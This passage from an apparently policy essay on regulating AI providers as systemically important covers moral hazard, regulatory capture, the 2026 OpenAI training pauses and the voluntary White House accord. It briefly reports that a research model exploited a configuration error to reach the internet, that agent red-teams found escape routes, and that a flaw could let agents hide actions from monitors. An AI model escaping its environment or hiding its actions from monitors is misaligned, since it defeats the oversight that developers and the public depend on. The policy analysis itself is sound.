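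Expecting a rescue can make customers as well as developers careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. When American authorities protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, they gave large depositors elsewhere less reason to check whether their own bank was safe. Officially calling an AI provider systemically important might similarly lead customers to assume that the government would keep it running. More of them might then choose it and neglect their backups, which would increase the concentration that had worried regulators.

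Regulators can also come to serve the companies they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. Mehta recommends a waiting period before officials can join AI companies, public records of private meetings, and enough technical staff to check companies' claims. Mehta also considers the opposite danger, that a government will use safety reports to spy on developers, punish those it dislikes, or demand secret access to their models. Mehta's proposed protections include legal limits on how officials can use the reports, court review, and an expiry date unless lawmakers renew the system.

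Heavy requirements could also favour large firms. A $20 million annual compliance programme would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, but 40 percent at one with sales of $50 million. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If the rules drove out smaller providers, safety would also be affected, because more users would share the same few models. Mehta would apply the strictest rules only to the largest developers and offer smaller ones grants and free compliance tools.

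Finally, companies might improve their scores without reducing the danger. Banks have done this by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. The latest Basel rules limit this by setting a floor. If the standard method gives a bank risk-adjusted assets of 100, its own model can't lower the figure below 72.5. Mehta wants a standard method for Compute-at-Risk to play the same role. Developers would publish both the standard figure and their own so that outsiders can see the difference.

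### Voluntary restraint in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. After the July attack on Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, though smaller-scale training had resumed. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

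In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, and OpenAI says it has fixed both. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

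These pauses show that a leading developer can stop valuable work quickly and use the time to find weaknesses. But OpenAI decided when each pause began, what it covered and when it was safe to resume. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that neither group had verified this. The pauses also affected research and training, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if a developer switched off a model that thousands of firms were using.

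On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page agreement. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

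In December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These dates make the accord easier to judge, since anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good.

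The table compares these voluntary steps with a binding version of Mehta's system.

| | OpenAI's pauses | The accord | Binding system-wide rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | One company | Six companies that chose to sign | Every developer above a set level |
| Who decides that a danger is over | OpenAI | Each company, after its audits | A regulator |
| Penalty for ignoring a warning | None specific to the pause | None in the accord | Fines or restrictions |
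| Shared weaknesses across companies | Not covered | No duty to look for them | A coordinator compares reports |
| Time to begin | Days | Months | Probably years |

Like the FSB's practices for banks, the accord is mostly microprudential and does nothing to stop thousands of customers from relying on the same model. But the companies agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, so they could choose to discuss shared weaknesses.

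Voluntary restraint also has an incentive problem. Suppose a pause by any one of the six companies reduces the expected damage to each of them by $5 million. Pausing costs a company $30 million if its rivals carry on, but only $10 million if everyone pauses. If all six pause, each gains $30 million and pays $10 million, for a net gain of $20 million. But a company that carries on while the other five pause gains $25 million and pays nothing. Each company therefore has an incentive to carry on while the others pause, unless a rule binds them all.

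Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about prevention. In their model, companies spend too little on it because part of the benefit goes to others whom a failure would have affected, and the shortfall grows the further failures can spread. This is a good argument for binding rules on the most connected providers, but it depends on regulators knowing roughly what to require. Silicon Valley Bank was subject to binding rules and regular supervision, yet its regulators and supervisors missed or underestimated a fairly simple problem.

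The prospects for binding American rules changed in November 2026, when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. They think states may act before Congress does, and it is still unclear what either would pass.

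In the meantime, Mehta's idea of starting with voluntary reports and later making them compulsory could build on the accord. The companies could have their auditors use a common format and send the government a list of the essential services that depend on each model. That would cost far less than a pause and wouldn't require agreement on how likely a catastrophe is. It would also let regulators find the 5,000 firms before a fault appeared.
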